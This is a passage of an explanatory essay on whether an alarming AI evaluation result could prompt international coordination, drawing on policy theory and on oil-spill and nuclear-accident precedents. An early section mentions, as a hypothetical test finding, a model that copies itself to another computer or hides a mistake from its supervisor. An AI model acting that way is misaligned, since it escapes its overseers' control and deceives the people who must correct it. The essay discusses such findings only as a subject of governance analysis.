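# Would an alarming AI evaluation result trigger international coordination?

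## What is being asked, and how can a shock change policy?

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance covers the laws, standards, international agreements and company policies that guide how people build and use AI. Most of it is national or voluntary. No treaty among the leading AI powers limits how capable a model their companies may build, and many people who work on AI policy doubt that governments will accept such limits until something frightens them. This could be a finding from a controlled test that an AI model can do something very dangerous or has begun to behave dangerously. Whether such a finding would lead states to act together is partly a question about AI and partly one about how governments respond to shocks, which political scientists have studied since the 1980s.

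### Tests of AI models

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers write a set of tasks and give the model any tools the tasks require, such as a web browser or a computer it can operate. They run the model many times and score the results, often against those of human experts on the same tasks. Developers evaluate their own models before and after release. Some governments, including the UK's, have AI security institutes that also test models. Nonprofits, universities and specialist firms do too, with as much access as the developer grants. Most of the worry concerns frontier models, the most capable at a given time.

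Alarming results come in two kinds. The first, a capability finding, shows that the model can do something when testers ask for it, such as find and exploit an unknown flaw in a common operating system or talk a novice through the steps of growing a dangerous virus. Testers work hard to draw out such abilities, but a failure proves little because a cleverer prompt might have succeeded. A success is difficult to dispute, though it doesn't show whether a real criminal could do the same outside the laboratory.

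A behaviour finding shows that a model did something nobody asked for. For example, a model told to finish ordinary office work might copy itself to another computer or hide a mistake from its supervisor. The frequency and setting of such acts matter a great deal, and critics can reply that the testers built a scenario that invited them. Behaviour findings also present governments with a different problem from capability findings. When a model has a dangerous capability, governments must decide who may use it, and they have long experience of restricting access to dangerous things. They have much less experience with the question that dangerous behaviour raises, which is whether anyone, including the model's maker, controls it.

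Developers already attach consequences to some evaluation results. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes the thresholds in three developers' safety policies: Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's High and Critical risk categories and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. A threshold is a preset level of capability or risk that triggers a stated action, such as strengthening safeguards or withholding the model. Mengesha objects that these triggers work only within one company and for one category of hazard at a time. Anthropic has proposed that a developer may lower a required safeguard if another developer passes the same threshold without it. So a result can trigger a set response from the company that found it without affecting any government, and competition can weaken the company's response.

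### What would count as coordination, and as a trigger

International coordination means joint action by states, and it comes in degrees. Four steps are worth keeping apart, because the lower ones cost a government very little:

- Statements: governments declare a shared view. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that advanced AI carries serious risks.
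- Information channels: states undertake to warn each other. The International Health Regulations oblige governments to report certain disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization within a fixed time.
- Common standards: states apply the same technical rules at home. After the financial crisis of 2008, banking regulators agreed in the Basel III accord on how much capital banks must hold.
- Binding limits with verification: states give something up and let others check. Under a treaty of 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles in front of each other's inspectors.

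A result triggers coordination if states would not have coordinated without it, or would have done so much later. The fact that coordination followed a result is only weak evidence that the result caused it. For example, a summit communiqué might cite a frightening test that had no effect on the agreement, because the hosts had set the date a year earlier and diplomats had already settled the commitments. Stronger evidence would be a stalled negotiation that advances within weeks of the result, or a government that drops its opposition to a proposal and cites the finding as its reason.

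The "much sooner" half of the definition matters because governments rarely invent a policy in the weeks after a shock. The Exxon Valdez oil spill is a standard example from domestic politics. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, credit the spill with breaking a years-long deadlock in the US Congress, which then passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The spill still counts as a trigger, because without it the deadlock would presumably have continued.

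### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon set out a theory of policy change in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of the US federal government. As Cairney and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple streams analysis* (2016), noticing problems, producing solutions and having the will to act are separate streams of activity in this theory, and they can occur in any order and run at very different speeds. Kingdon rejected the textbook sequence, in which a government notices a problem, officials work out the options and ministers choose the best one. In his theory, major change becomes possible only when all three streams come together.

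Kingdon's problem stream contains all the problems that compete for policymakers' attention, only a few of which get serious attention. Statistics that track a condition over time (indicators) can draw attention to a problem, as can feedback from existing programmes, but often it takes an event. A problem's objective severity does not by itself determine how much attention it gets. Kingdon thought that even a major event would fail to hold attention unless it reinforced a worry "already in the back of people's minds". Much also depends on who tells the most persuasive story about the problem, because people can understand almost any problem in several ways. Cairney and Zahariadis give the example of tobacco, which governments have treated at different times as a source of jobs and tax revenue, as a legal product whose users harm only themselves, and as an epidemic. An AI test result is at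 least as open to interpretation. One official may see it as a defect in a product, another as a threat to the public, and a third as proof that the country needs the technology before its rivals have it.

Solutions develop slowly in the policy stream. Civil servants, academics, legislative staff and analysts at interest groups circulate proposals, criticise them and amend them until the community of specialists can accept the result. Kingdon called this process softening. A proposal has to look technically workable, fit the specialists' values, come at a tolerable cost, seem acceptable to the public and stand a reasonable chance with elected politicians. All this takes far longer than a burst of public attention lasts, so the solution usually has to exist before the burst begins. Cairney and Zahariadis add that attention to a problem may rise and persist only where policymakers know that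 a solution is available. If they are right, attention to a terrifying result that nobody has a proposal for would fade faster than attention to a milder one for which a draft agreement already exists.

The politics stream concerns whether policymakers have the motive and opportunity to change policy. They may change their minds because they sense a shift in the national mood or hear of one from parties and interest groups. Often they do not, and policy change has to wait until an election replaces them.

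When the three streams coincide, a policy window opens, which is a short period when a major policy change is possible. Most windows close unused. When one is used, it is usually with the help of a policy entrepreneur, a person or group that has a proposal ready and pushes it when the window opens. Kingdon pictured these people waiting in and around government for a problem to which they could attach their solution. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, describes how entrepreneurs identify an unmet need, choose a remedy, bear the personal, political or financial risk of promoting it, and assemble a team. To succeed, they need a story that appeals to policymakers, a solution that was available before they drew attention to the problem, and good timing.

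Kingdon's theory is popular, which is both a strength and a reason for caution. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, counted 334 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied it, on 66 countries. About two thirds of the articles were on health, governance or the environment. Foreign relations, defence and technology, the three fields closest to an AI agreement, shared the last 19% with thirteen others. Critics also complain that scholars use Kingdon's terms without agreeing on what they mean, and a theory used loosely enough can be made to fit almost any outcome once the outcome is known. It is more useful for identifying what is missing from a situation than for forecasting.

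An agreement between the United States and China needs policy windows to be open in both countries at the same time, a difficulty Kingdon did not have to consider because a law needs only one. The national mood and the role of interest groups also differ greatly between the two political systems. In Kingdon's account, presidents are good at raising problems but poor at getting major change through Congress, though Cairney and Zahariadis note that foreign policy may be an exception. An agreement that a head of government can conclude alone would face fewer obstacles at home, but it would probably be weaker.

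### Birkland's focusing events

Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" for a crisis that draws attention to a problem, but he left it vague. Birkland (1997) made it precise enough to use in research in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Birkland defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that people can reasonably describe as harmful or as revealing possible future harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community of interest, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

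The word "potential" matters to the theory because nobody can tell beforehand whether a given event will have much effect. DeLeo, Taylor, Birkland and their co-authors summarise later research, which found that most disasters bring more critical news coverage and official attention, but many have no further effect. The agenda changes when an event exposes a failure of existing policy and the government begins to look for a remedy. Petridou and colleagues describe the mechanism as "if only", because advocates can argue that the event would not have happened, or would have been less severe, if only somebody had acted.

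An event is more likely to change policy if it is sudden, severe or geographically widespread. Suddenness helps partly because officials can then treat the harm as unforeseeable, which shifts the blame from people to chance. How people frame the event narrows the range of solutions that seem to fit it, and the institutions already working in the field affect how long attention lasts. On the evidence that DeLeo and colleagues review, windows for policy change open through accumulated experience of the same problem, and sometimes through the experience of neighbours. One-off events tend not to open them.

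An event can put a problem on the agenda without leading to a law. School shootings in the United States draw enormous attention but seldom change policy, because the debate is bitterly divided and each side floods it with its own account of the problem. When a law does pass, it may have little to do with the cause of the disaster. Between March and August 2020, the US Congress passed eleven acts in response to COVID-19. They paid for relief, testing and care, but none was meant to prevent another pandemic. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public alarm generally subsides once people see what the remedies would cost. Birkland is somewhat more hopeful, since a few events do produce lasting institutions. The attacks of September 11, 2001 changed aviation security across the world, so a shock can sometimes lead to common international practice.

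All of those cases began with visible destruction, and most of the studies concern the United States, so the research supports only limited conclusions about whether an AI test score would lead to a treaty.

### What governments do after the shock

Birkland mainly studies how an event gets onto the agenda. *Policy Shock* (2017), edited by the historian Edward Balleisen with Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, covers how governments then decide what to do about it. The editors' premise is that responses to crises vary widely. Some are cosmetic and mask inaction, while others create stronger incentives, require more transparency, reorganise government agencies or tighten standards. To find out why, the editors gathered ten historical case studies from offshore oil, nuclear power and finance.

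In the book's *Introduction*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) describe how a shock can change policy in several stages. First, a consensus has to form that the event was a crisis. Agencies, legislative committees, think tanks, citizens' groups and often an official commission then investigate its causes and ask whether better policy could have prevented it. Only after that do they argue over which rules to change, if any, and a proposal can fail at any of these stages.

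*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen 2014), a conference talk from the same project, lists factors that separate significant change from cosmetic change. One is how much a government had already invested in reforms that opponents had blocked, which is the same idea as Kingdon's policy window. Another is the magnitude of the harm, together with the presence of recognisable villains and victims. A third is proximity, meaning whether people see implications for themselves. Geographic distance is only part of this, since a country may dismiss a disaster next door because its own technology or institutions seem different. A fourth is the quality of the story that advocates tell. The last is repetition, since a series of crises adds to the political pressure and gives specialists time to refine their ideas.

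Balleisen also observed that the process often takes a decade or more, as with the reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, because causes are hard to establish and rules are hard to write and implement. This may be the project's most awkward finding for AI, because developers release new frontier models every few months. A response that took ten years would govern systems long out of use. Part of the editors' answer is a standing body of expert investigators, like the US National Transportation Safety Board or the Dutch Safety Board, which can start work on a crisis's causes at once. AI security institutes are perhaps the nearest equivalent in AI, although their main work is testing models rather than investigating failures.

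The book studies industrialised democracies, so it is little help in predicting how China would respond. It is also more about regulation than diplomacy, and its cases all begin with an actual spill, accident or crash rather than a forecast of one.

### Does an evaluation result fit?

DeLeo and colleagues checked COVID-19 against each part of Birkland's definition. They concluded that the pandemic, despite its effects, did not meet the definition because it was neither sudden nor confined to one area, and officials knew of it before the public did. An alarming evaluation result can be checked in the same way.

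| Part of Birkland's definition | Does an alarming evaluation result fit? |
|---|---|
| Sudden | Partly. The announcement comes on one day, but the ability has often been growing from model to model. |
| Relatively rare | Less and less. Developers publish test results with their major releases, and worrying ones can become routine. |
| Harmful, or revealing possible future harm | Yes, through the second half of the phrase. Usually nobody has come to harm. |
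| Harm concentrated on a definable area or community | Seldom. A flaw in banking software has an obvious community of victims; a general tendency to deceive has none. |
| Known to policymakers and the public at the same time | No. The developer knows first, then perhaps a government institute, and the public last. |

Birkland's wording allows for a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, so even without victims, an evaluation result could qualify as a focusing event. But it would lack much of what gives focusing events their force, because there would be no pictures and no survivors to testify before a committee. The obvious party to blame is the developer, which often also ran the test and published the result. If blame falls on whoever discloses, other companies will conclude that they should disclose less.

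It also matters who learns of the result first. When everybody hears of a disaster at once, nobody has had time to prepare a reassuring account of it. US health officials learned of COVID-19 at least a week before the general public. A developer may know of an evaluation result months before the public does, and it chooses when to publish, how to word the finding and how much detail to include. By the time a legislator reads about the finding, the company can usually say that it has dealt with the problem. That may be true of the model in question without reducing the general danger.

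A test score is also easier to dispute than an oil slick because it needs more interpretation. Mengesha cites work by Lukošiūtė and Swanda in which even sophisticated capability evaluations failed to capture how risk develops in the real world, especially when adversaries adapt. Mengesha also draws on experiments in which groups of players must jointly pay to avoid a climate catastrophe. Contributions collapsed when the players were unsure where the point of no return lay or what would happen beyond it, even among people who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. An evaluation could help states considerably if it showed where the danger begins and all of them believed it, but a contested evaluation leaves them uncertain and with an excuse to wait.

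On balance, an evaluation result looks more like an indicator, one more data point in a rising trend, than like one of Birkland's disasters. DeLeo and colleagues argue that indicators and events lie on a continuum, and that indicators which accumulate fast enough can dominate the agenda much as a disaster does. A cluster of similar findings from several developers within a few weeks might therefore achieve what a single finding could not, and Balleisen's point about repeated crises supports the same guess. But when cases of avian influenza accumulated gradually in the 2000s, governments used the time to prepare for a pandemic, revising emergency structures and vaccine liability law, and did little about the underlying source of the risk. If AI followed that pattern, governments would respond to steadily worsening test results with warning channels and emergency plans well before they limited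 what anyone may build.

### Warning shots and three expectations

People in AI policy more often speak of a "warning shot", an event that reveals a greater danger to come without itself being a catastrophe. The term overlaps with "focusing event", but a warning shot is defined by the information it provides, whereas a focusing event depends on how many people notice it, how suddenly, and whether they notice together. An evaluation result can easily be a warning shot to the specialists who understand it without being a focusing event for anyone else.

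People disagree about what such a warning shot would do. Some think a shock is needed because strict limits require sacrifices that states won't accept on argument alone. Mengesha reports that many researchers expect stringent measures to become politically feasible only after harmful incidents or near-misses.

Others reply that a shock will not be enough, because it draws attention to a problem but an agreement also needs a text, institutions and willing governments. Mengesha leans this way, and argues that AI governance has to build its capacity for coordination before a focusing event, whereas other fields usually build theirs in response to one.

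Others fear that a shock may do harm, because an open policy window favours whichever proposal is most ready, and a government that learns of a powerful new capability may decide to acquire it. As an example from outside AI, Petridou and colleagues cite George W. Bush and Dick Cheney's use of the political climate after September 11 to make the case for invading Iraq.

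## Why did some oil spills change the rules while others did not?

Oil spills are a good test of how shocks affect international rules. Governments have faced many of them, the harm can be measured at least roughly, and since the 1960s states have taken the problem to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency where governments agree on shipping rules. The five spills below range from one that led to a new branch of international law to one that changed very little outside a single government department. The tonnages for Torrey Canyon, Exxon Valdez and Prestige come from *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* by ITOPF, which the shipping industry funds to advise on spills.

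| Spill | Date | Tonnes of oil | What followed | Months after the spill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torrey Canyon, off Cornwall | March 1967 | 119,000 | Conventions on liability and intervention; later the MARPOL convention | 32; about 80 |
| Exxon Valdez, Alaska | March 1989 | 37,000 | US Oil Pollution Act; international double-hull rule | 17; 35 |
| Erika, off Brittany | December 1999 | 10,000–18,000 | Faster international phase-out of single hulls | 16 |
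| Prestige, off Galicia | November 2002 | 63,000 | EU port ban; similar international rule | 8; 13 |
| Deepwater Horizon, Gulf of Mexico | April 2010 | About 670,000 | New US offshore regulators; no treaty | 17; none |

The months run to the adoption of each rule. Entry into force could take years longer.

### Torrey Canyon and the long wait for MARPOL

On 18 March 1967 the supertanker Torrey Canyon hit a reef between Land's End and the Scilly Isles. Its oil fouled 120 miles of Cornish coast and 50 miles of Normandy. *Ships that Changed the Law* (Rares, 2017) describes how little the law of the time offered the victims. The ship belonged to a Bermudian company, flew the Liberian flag, had an Italian crew and was on charter to British Petroleum. To get the owners into court, Britain had to arrest one of their other tankers, which it did in Singapore. France tried to catch the same tanker there,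 failed, and had to wait a year for another chance in Rotterdam. Even then, English law let the owners cap their liability at about £1.75 million, roughly a quarter of what the two governments wanted. The governments eventually settled for £3 million.

Britain asked the IMO for new rules before the settlement was reached. The IMO set up a legal committee, and the Comité Maritime International, an association of maritime lawyers, produced its own draft. Rares repeats a story that two of the association's members wrote what became the convention in a kitchen. In November 1969 a conference in Brussels adopted the Civil Liability Convention, which made the tanker's owner liable and settled which courts could hear a claim. A second convention allowed coastal states to intervene on the high seas when a damaged ship threatened them with oil. Britain had already bombed the wreck, and MarineLink's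 *Today in Maritime History* describes the second convention as ratifying that action.

Both agreements dealt with the aftermath of a spill. Prevention was harder, because it meant changing the ships. States adopted the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, known as MARPOL, in November 1973, but five years later it still had no legal force. The IMO's history of the treaty, *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL)*, attributes a 1978 protocol to a run of tanker accidents in 1976 and 1977. The protocol absorbed the original convention, and the combined treaty took effect in October 1983, sixteen and a half years after the Torrey Canyon. That disaster had helped to produce the convention, but it took a second cluster of accidents to bring it into force, which fits Balleisen's point about repetition.

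The political scientist Ronald Mitchell (1995) explains in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* how the treaty came to require expensive equipment. Tankers used to carry seawater as ballast in their empty cargo tanks and pump it out with the oil residue. MARPOL required large new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which cost about $5 million a ship and brought the owner no return. Most shipping states objected, but in Mitchell's account they gave way largely to avert an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. The United States had therefore sought double hulls a decade before the Exxon Valdez spill and settled for less.

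### How an American law became an international rule

The Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska on 24 March 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990. *How Long to Pass an Oil Spill Bill?* (Mulkern, 2010) reports that work on a single oil-spill law had begun about ten years earlier, and that the spill broke a deadlock over whether federal law should override state law. After the spill, the oil industry supported a bill, President George H. W. Bush wanted environmental achievements for a re-election campaign, and the House passed its version by 375 votes to 5.

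The act required tankers calling at US ports to have double hulls. A double hull puts a second layer of steel around the cargo, so a grounding that tears the outer layer does not necessarily spill oil. Congress applied the requirement to new ships almost immediately and phased it in for existing ships through 2015. The rule applied whatever flag a tanker flew, so an owner in Greece or Norway could avoid it only by giving up trade with the United States.

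In November 1990, three months after the act passed, the United States proposed an international double-hull requirement at the IMO. Member states adopted one on 6 March 1992, as an amendment to MARPOL. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2000)142-4* (2000) states that the IMO "had to take action" after the unilateral American decision. The Commission had an interest in making this claim, since it was then defending a unilateral measure of its own. But the timing supports the claim, because states that had dropped double hulls during negotiations in the 1970s accepted them sixteen months after the American proposal.

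The Commission's memorandum also shows why one country's port rule puts pressure on others. The owner of a tanker barred from American ports can send it somewhere with looser rules. A study for the Commission estimated that between 2000 and 2025 an average of 15% of crude oil tankers would be barred from US waters but still legal under MARPOL, and Europe expected to receive a growing share of the oldest ships. So once the United States had acted, other countries' coasts would become less safe if their governments did nothing.

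Unlike the American rule, the international rule accepted other hull designs that gave equal protection, and it let many old tankers trade for longer. The United States started the international rule but never fully joined it. The Coast Guard explained in the Federal Register (1995) that the country had reserved its position when the IMO adopted the rule because of technical differences with its own act. Ten years later, the United States was still formally holding foreign tankers to the 1990 act instead.

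### Europe uses the same method

The Erika broke in two off Brittany on 12 December 1999. Oil & Gas Journal's *IMO plans to speed single-hulls' phase out; VLCCs hit hard* put the spill at 10,000 to 18,000 tonnes, far less than the Torrey Canyon's. Within months the European Commission proposed to ban old single-hull tankers from EU ports, whatever their flag, on the same schedule as the United States. The IMO objected that the ships would go to Africa or Asia instead. In edie's *European Commission sets the stage for tighter control of oil tankers*, its spokesperson also pointed out that Europeans had earlier strongly opposed the American rule.

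The IMO nevertheless adopted a faster worldwide timetable in April 2001, and the EU then dropped the idea of separate rules for European waters, as MarineLink's *EU Erika I Proposals Close to Adoption* (2001) reported. The Commission accepted weaker terms to get this agreement. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1726/2003* (2003) acknowledges that the negotiated age limits were looser than the Commission's original proposal "on all accounts".

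When the Prestige sank off Spain in November 2002, it was 26 years old, the same age as the Erika. The European Commission had a tougher proposal ready within about five weeks. Without waiting for the IMO, the EU banned single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil from its ports from 21 October 2003, with a few exceptions. The fifteen member states had meanwhile submitted similar proposals to the IMO, and the regulation's preamble called for a worldwide rule before the end of the year. IMO officials disliked being pre-empted again, but the IMO soon agreed to a faster phase-out. MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Accelerated Single-Hull Tanker Phase-Out* (2003) reported the decision on 8 December, less than seven weeks after the European ban began. The new timetable brought the final date for the oldest class of tankers forward from 2007 to 2005, and for the others from 2015 to 2010, with exceptions for ships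 that passed an inspection.

The IMO might have tightened the timetable without European pressure, since Spain and France had just suffered two disasters and had allies, but it seems less likely that it would have done so within thirteen months.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers. The Congressional Research Service's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (2014) puts the official estimate of the leak at 4.9 million barrels, nearly nineteen times the volume the Exxon Valdez spilled.

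By October 2011 the Obama administration had broken up the agency that both sold drilling leases and policed the drillers, and had given responsibility for safety to a separate bureau. Congress did much less. Two years after the spill, members of the commission that President Obama had appointed to investigate it graded the progress made. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress falls short on oil spill safety, panel says* (2012) reported a B for the administration, a C+ for the industry and a D for Congress, which had passed no law in response. A few months later Congress passed a law to send most of the civil penalties to the Gulf states for restoration. Much like the COVID-19 acts of 2020, the law provided relief, but it did nothing to make drilling safer.

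The fight over liability shows how an earlier response can hinder a later one. The Oil Pollution Act had capped an offshore driller's liability for damages at $75 million, with exceptions for clean-up costs and gross negligence, because Bush threatened to veto a bill without a cap. In 2010 Senate Democrats tried to lift it. According to Mulkern, the oil industry's trade association, most Republicans and some Democrats from oil-producing states resisted, arguing that unlimited liability would drive out smaller companies. Five years after the spill, NRDC's *Offshore-Drilling Safety Gets an F* found that Congress had still not raised or abolished the cap.

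Deepwater Horizon did not lead to a treaty on transboundary oil pollution either. Indonesia had been pressing for one since 2009, when the Montara well blew out off Australia and sent oil towards the Indonesian coast. Deepwater Horizon seemed to help at first. In November 2010 the IMO's Legal Committee agreed to recommend adding the subject to the organisation's strategic plan, and supporters cited both accidents. But in April 2012 member states including the United Kingdom, Norway, the United States and Canada blocked the change and left the subject to "any other business", Östman (2012) reported for the environmental group Bellona. Denmark and Indonesia kept trying, and by 2015 they had a working group of 33 countries and a draft of non-binding guidance, according to Maritime Professional's *Transboundary Oil Pollution Debated in IMO* (2015).

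### What explains the difference?

The size of the harm explains very little about which spills changed the rules. Deepwater Horizon was by far the largest of the five spills, yet the smallest, the Erika, changed the rules for tankers everywhere. The Exxon Valdez ranks only 36th on ITOPF's list of tanker spills. The second-largest, from the ABT Summer in 1991, released 260,000 tonnes some 700 nautical miles off Angola and is little known outside shipping. ITOPF notes that several of the largest spills needed little or no clean-up because the oil never reached a coast. Harm that people can see on a beach probably matters more than tonnage, but it doesn't explain the difference either, because Deepwater Horizon's oil reached the Gulf coast and was on television for months.

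The availability of a technical fix explains the difference better, but not completely. Double hulls were a known design that inspectors could check for, and they were cheap for the people who would ultimately pay. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) estimated that converting the world fleet would cost about $30 billion over twenty years, or around ten cents per barrel of oil. But double hulls were also available in the 1970s, when they were rejected. After Deepwater Horizon, Congress could easily have changed the liability cap, which was a number in a statute, and the tanker conventions offered an obvious model for a treaty. As Kingdon argued, a solution has to exist, but in these cases adoption also required something else.

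A fix can also be only partly ready. Governments required double hulls before they had finished the engineering rules for them. The Research Council found that some of the new double-hull tankers, which had no lengthwise wall dividing their cargo tanks, would on average spill about twice as much in an accident as better-divided designs. Some could also become unstable while loading.

Organised interests explain much of the difference between the American responses in 1990 and 2010. In 1990 the oil industry wanted a workable law and both parties wanted credit for it. In 2010 the industry opposed the central provision, and enough senators to block it represented states whose economies depended on drilling. The same explanation fits the four countries abroad that Östman names, which all had offshore oil industries. It fits tankers less well, because shipping states failed to stop the double-hull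 requirement even though they had objected to costly equipment for decades and were well represented at the IMO.

They lost because the United States and the EU controlled access to their ports, which were among the places where tanker owners most needed to unload. An offshore well stays where it is, and the government that licenses it also sets its safety rules and often earns money from it. Indonesia had no port or market access it could deny to Australia's wells. Of the four explanations, control of market access best explains why the double-hull rules succeeded and the offshore treaty failed, although there are too few cases to separate its effect cleanly from that of industry pressure.

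Market access does not explain every case. No country threatened to close its ports in 1969, yet the liability convention succeeded because the Torrey Canyon spill had exposed a gap that left almost any coastal state unprotected, and filling it mainly required shipowners to carry insurance. States can agree without coercion when the remedy is fairly cheap and most of them expect to need it.

### When the largest market is also the producer

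Two lessons follow for AI. First, a more frightening evaluation result will not necessarily bring a stronger response, so it would be a mistake to rely on a worse result to prompt coordination. Second, states may not need to agree on everything at the start, because one large market can sometimes set a rule and give other states good reasons to adopt it.

The second lesson has a serious limit when applied to AI. When the United States demanded double hulls, much of the cost fell on foreign shipowners. The Research Council expected the domestic tanker fleet to suffer more than the international one, but the country did not see its future in shipping. In AI, the United States is both the largest market and the home of the leading developers. A strict American rule would fall first on American companies, which can lobby against it as the drillers did. Deepwater Horizon is the closer precedent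 in that respect, because the United States helped to block an offshore agreement when its own industry stood to pay.

The tanker cases do not show that the EU, as an importer, could take the lead instead and impose a costly rule on a producer that is also the larger market. In 2000 and 2003 the EU was largely catching up with a standard that the United States already enforced, so it did not have to overcome American opposition. An AI developer could also keep its newest model out of Europe and sell it everywhere else.

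Port rules also worked because tankers had to come to port, where inspectors could examine them. Restricting sales of frontier AI models would leave gaps, because a model might do harm from inside its developer's own data centre before anyone had sold access to it, and a government that builds models for its own military doesn't need foreign customers.

If the United States imposed limits on AI at home, the tanker history gives some reason to expect that it would seek the same limits abroad, because its companies would not want to bear the cost alone. The United States took the double-hull proposal to the IMO within three months of passing its own law. But other countries followed partly because their shipowners wanted American business, and a Chinese developer that serves mainly Chinese customers would feel much less of that pressure.

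## Why did Chernobyl produce treaties within months when other nuclear accidents did not?

The oil spills differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause. Nuclear accidents are easier to compare because the same organisation handled the international response to the three best-known ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, its members rejected two proposed treaties. After Chernobyl in 1986, they adopted treaties on the same two subjects within five months. After Fukushima in 2011, which has the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, they agreed on a non-binding action plan.

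### The treaties that governments turned down

On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, overheated and partly melted. Very little radiation escaped and the accident injured nobody, but about 140,000 people fled the area. A presidential commission investigated, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning. By December the American nuclear industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects its members' plants, compares their performance and circulates reports of problems. Part of this might have happened without the accident. According to AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), the accident reinforced a tightening of regulation that had already begun, and utilities had already cancelled many planned reactors.

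Much less changed abroad, according to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997). Fischer was a senior IAEA official in 1979 and wrote the book for the agency's fortieth anniversary, so the account tends to reflect the view from its headquarters. The director general, Sigvard Eklund, recommended two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents promptly and one on helping a country that has suffered one. The agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states, turned both down because it thought clear guidelines would be enough. France, West Germany, Canada and Britain stressed that safety was a matter for national authorities.

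The guidelines took years to develop. The IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) covered practical questions such as who commands a foreign rescue team and who pays for it. Its *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) covered which accidents a state should report to its neighbours and what it should tell them. Both were voluntary. The agency had already circulated model assistance agreements in 1967, and some European states had begun signing bilateral agreements on speedy notification in 1977, as Watanabe noted in the IAEA's *Bulletin*. Specialists had worked on the same proposals for almost twenty years before most politicians took an interest, which is close to what Kingdon meant by softening.

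### From the explosion to the signatures

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On 28 April workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, measured abnormally high radiation. The Soviet government acknowledged an accident only after Sweden pressed it, and even then played down the severity. Soviet experts had taken part in the meeting that produced the guidelines on reporting, so they knew what other countries would expect. Fischer takes the two days of silence as proof that guidelines had not been enough. That is probably right, though a government willing to hide an explosion might have broken a treaty too.

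Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, went to Moscow in early May and was the first outsider to inspect the wrecked plant, which he viewed from the air. West Germany called for special sessions of the agency's governing bodies. On 14 May the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an international regime for the safe development of nuclear power. A week later the agency's Board decided to have experts draft the two agreements it had thought unnecessary after Three Mile Island.

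The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) contains the report of the experts who drafted the two conventions. They came from 62 states, met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August, and worked from drafts that the agency's staff had prepared. Ten days after they finished, Soviet scientists came to Vienna and gave a surprisingly frank account of the accident. On 26 September a special session of the agency's General Conference adopted both conventions and opened them for signature. Fischer calls this a speed record for an intergovernmental agreement.

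The conventions also took effect quickly because each needed the consent of only three states, followed by a thirty-day wait, whereas MARPOL had needed fifteen states with half of the world's merchant tonnage. The notification convention entered into force on 27 October and the assistance convention the following February. About 60 states had signed by the time Blix reported to the United Nations General Assembly that autumn, although many still had to ratify.

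### What the conventions require and what they leave out

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when radioactive material has crossed a border, or may do so, and could affect safety in another state. The state where the accident happened must immediately notify every state the accident may affect, directly or through the IAEA. It must then share what it knows about the cause, the size and composition of the release, the weather, and any protective measures. Each party names a contact point that other states can reach at any hour.

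The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency requires a state that receives a request for help to decide promptly whether it can provide any and on what terms, but the state may decline. Luxembourg's expert found the rules on payment unacceptable because they allowed a country that had caused an accident to charge a neighbour for helping it clean up.

Much of the convention's wording came from the 1985 guidelines, which had described a reportable event in nearly the same terms and included a closely matching list of facts to pass on. But the convention was vaguer about when the duty to notify begins. The guidelines tied notification to the plant's own emergency plan. If the operator alerted the local authorities and the emergency zone reached across a border, the neighbouring state should be told immediately. Under the convention, the state that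 had the accident judges whether it could matter abroad. Austria, Italy and Switzerland had proposed a trigger that was easier to check, which would have covered any accident serious enough for a government to protect its own population, but it was not adopted. Governments had accepted a more precise trigger when it did not bind them, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to turn the thresholds in AI developers' safety policies into treaty language.

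The longest argument was about nuclear weapons. Most delegations wanted states to report every accident, whatever its source, but the United States objected on grounds of national security. Its expert disclosed that until the day before the final meeting he had been instructed to oppose even an implicit reference to weapons. The delegations compromised by adding an article under which states "may" report other accidents. American, Soviet, British and Chinese experts indicated that their governments would do so voluntarily. India's expert complained that some countries would get away with what they wanted while the rest conformed, but did not block the text. The duty to notify does cover military reactors, which several delegations regarded as a real advance.

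Neither convention sets a safety standard for reactors, provides for inspections or makes a state pay for damage it causes abroad. The IAEA's *Draft of a Final Document* (1986), prepared for the special session, reaffirmed that each country is itself responsible for the safety of its nuclear plants. France, West Germany, Canada and Britain had taken the same position in 1979.

### The slower path to safety rules

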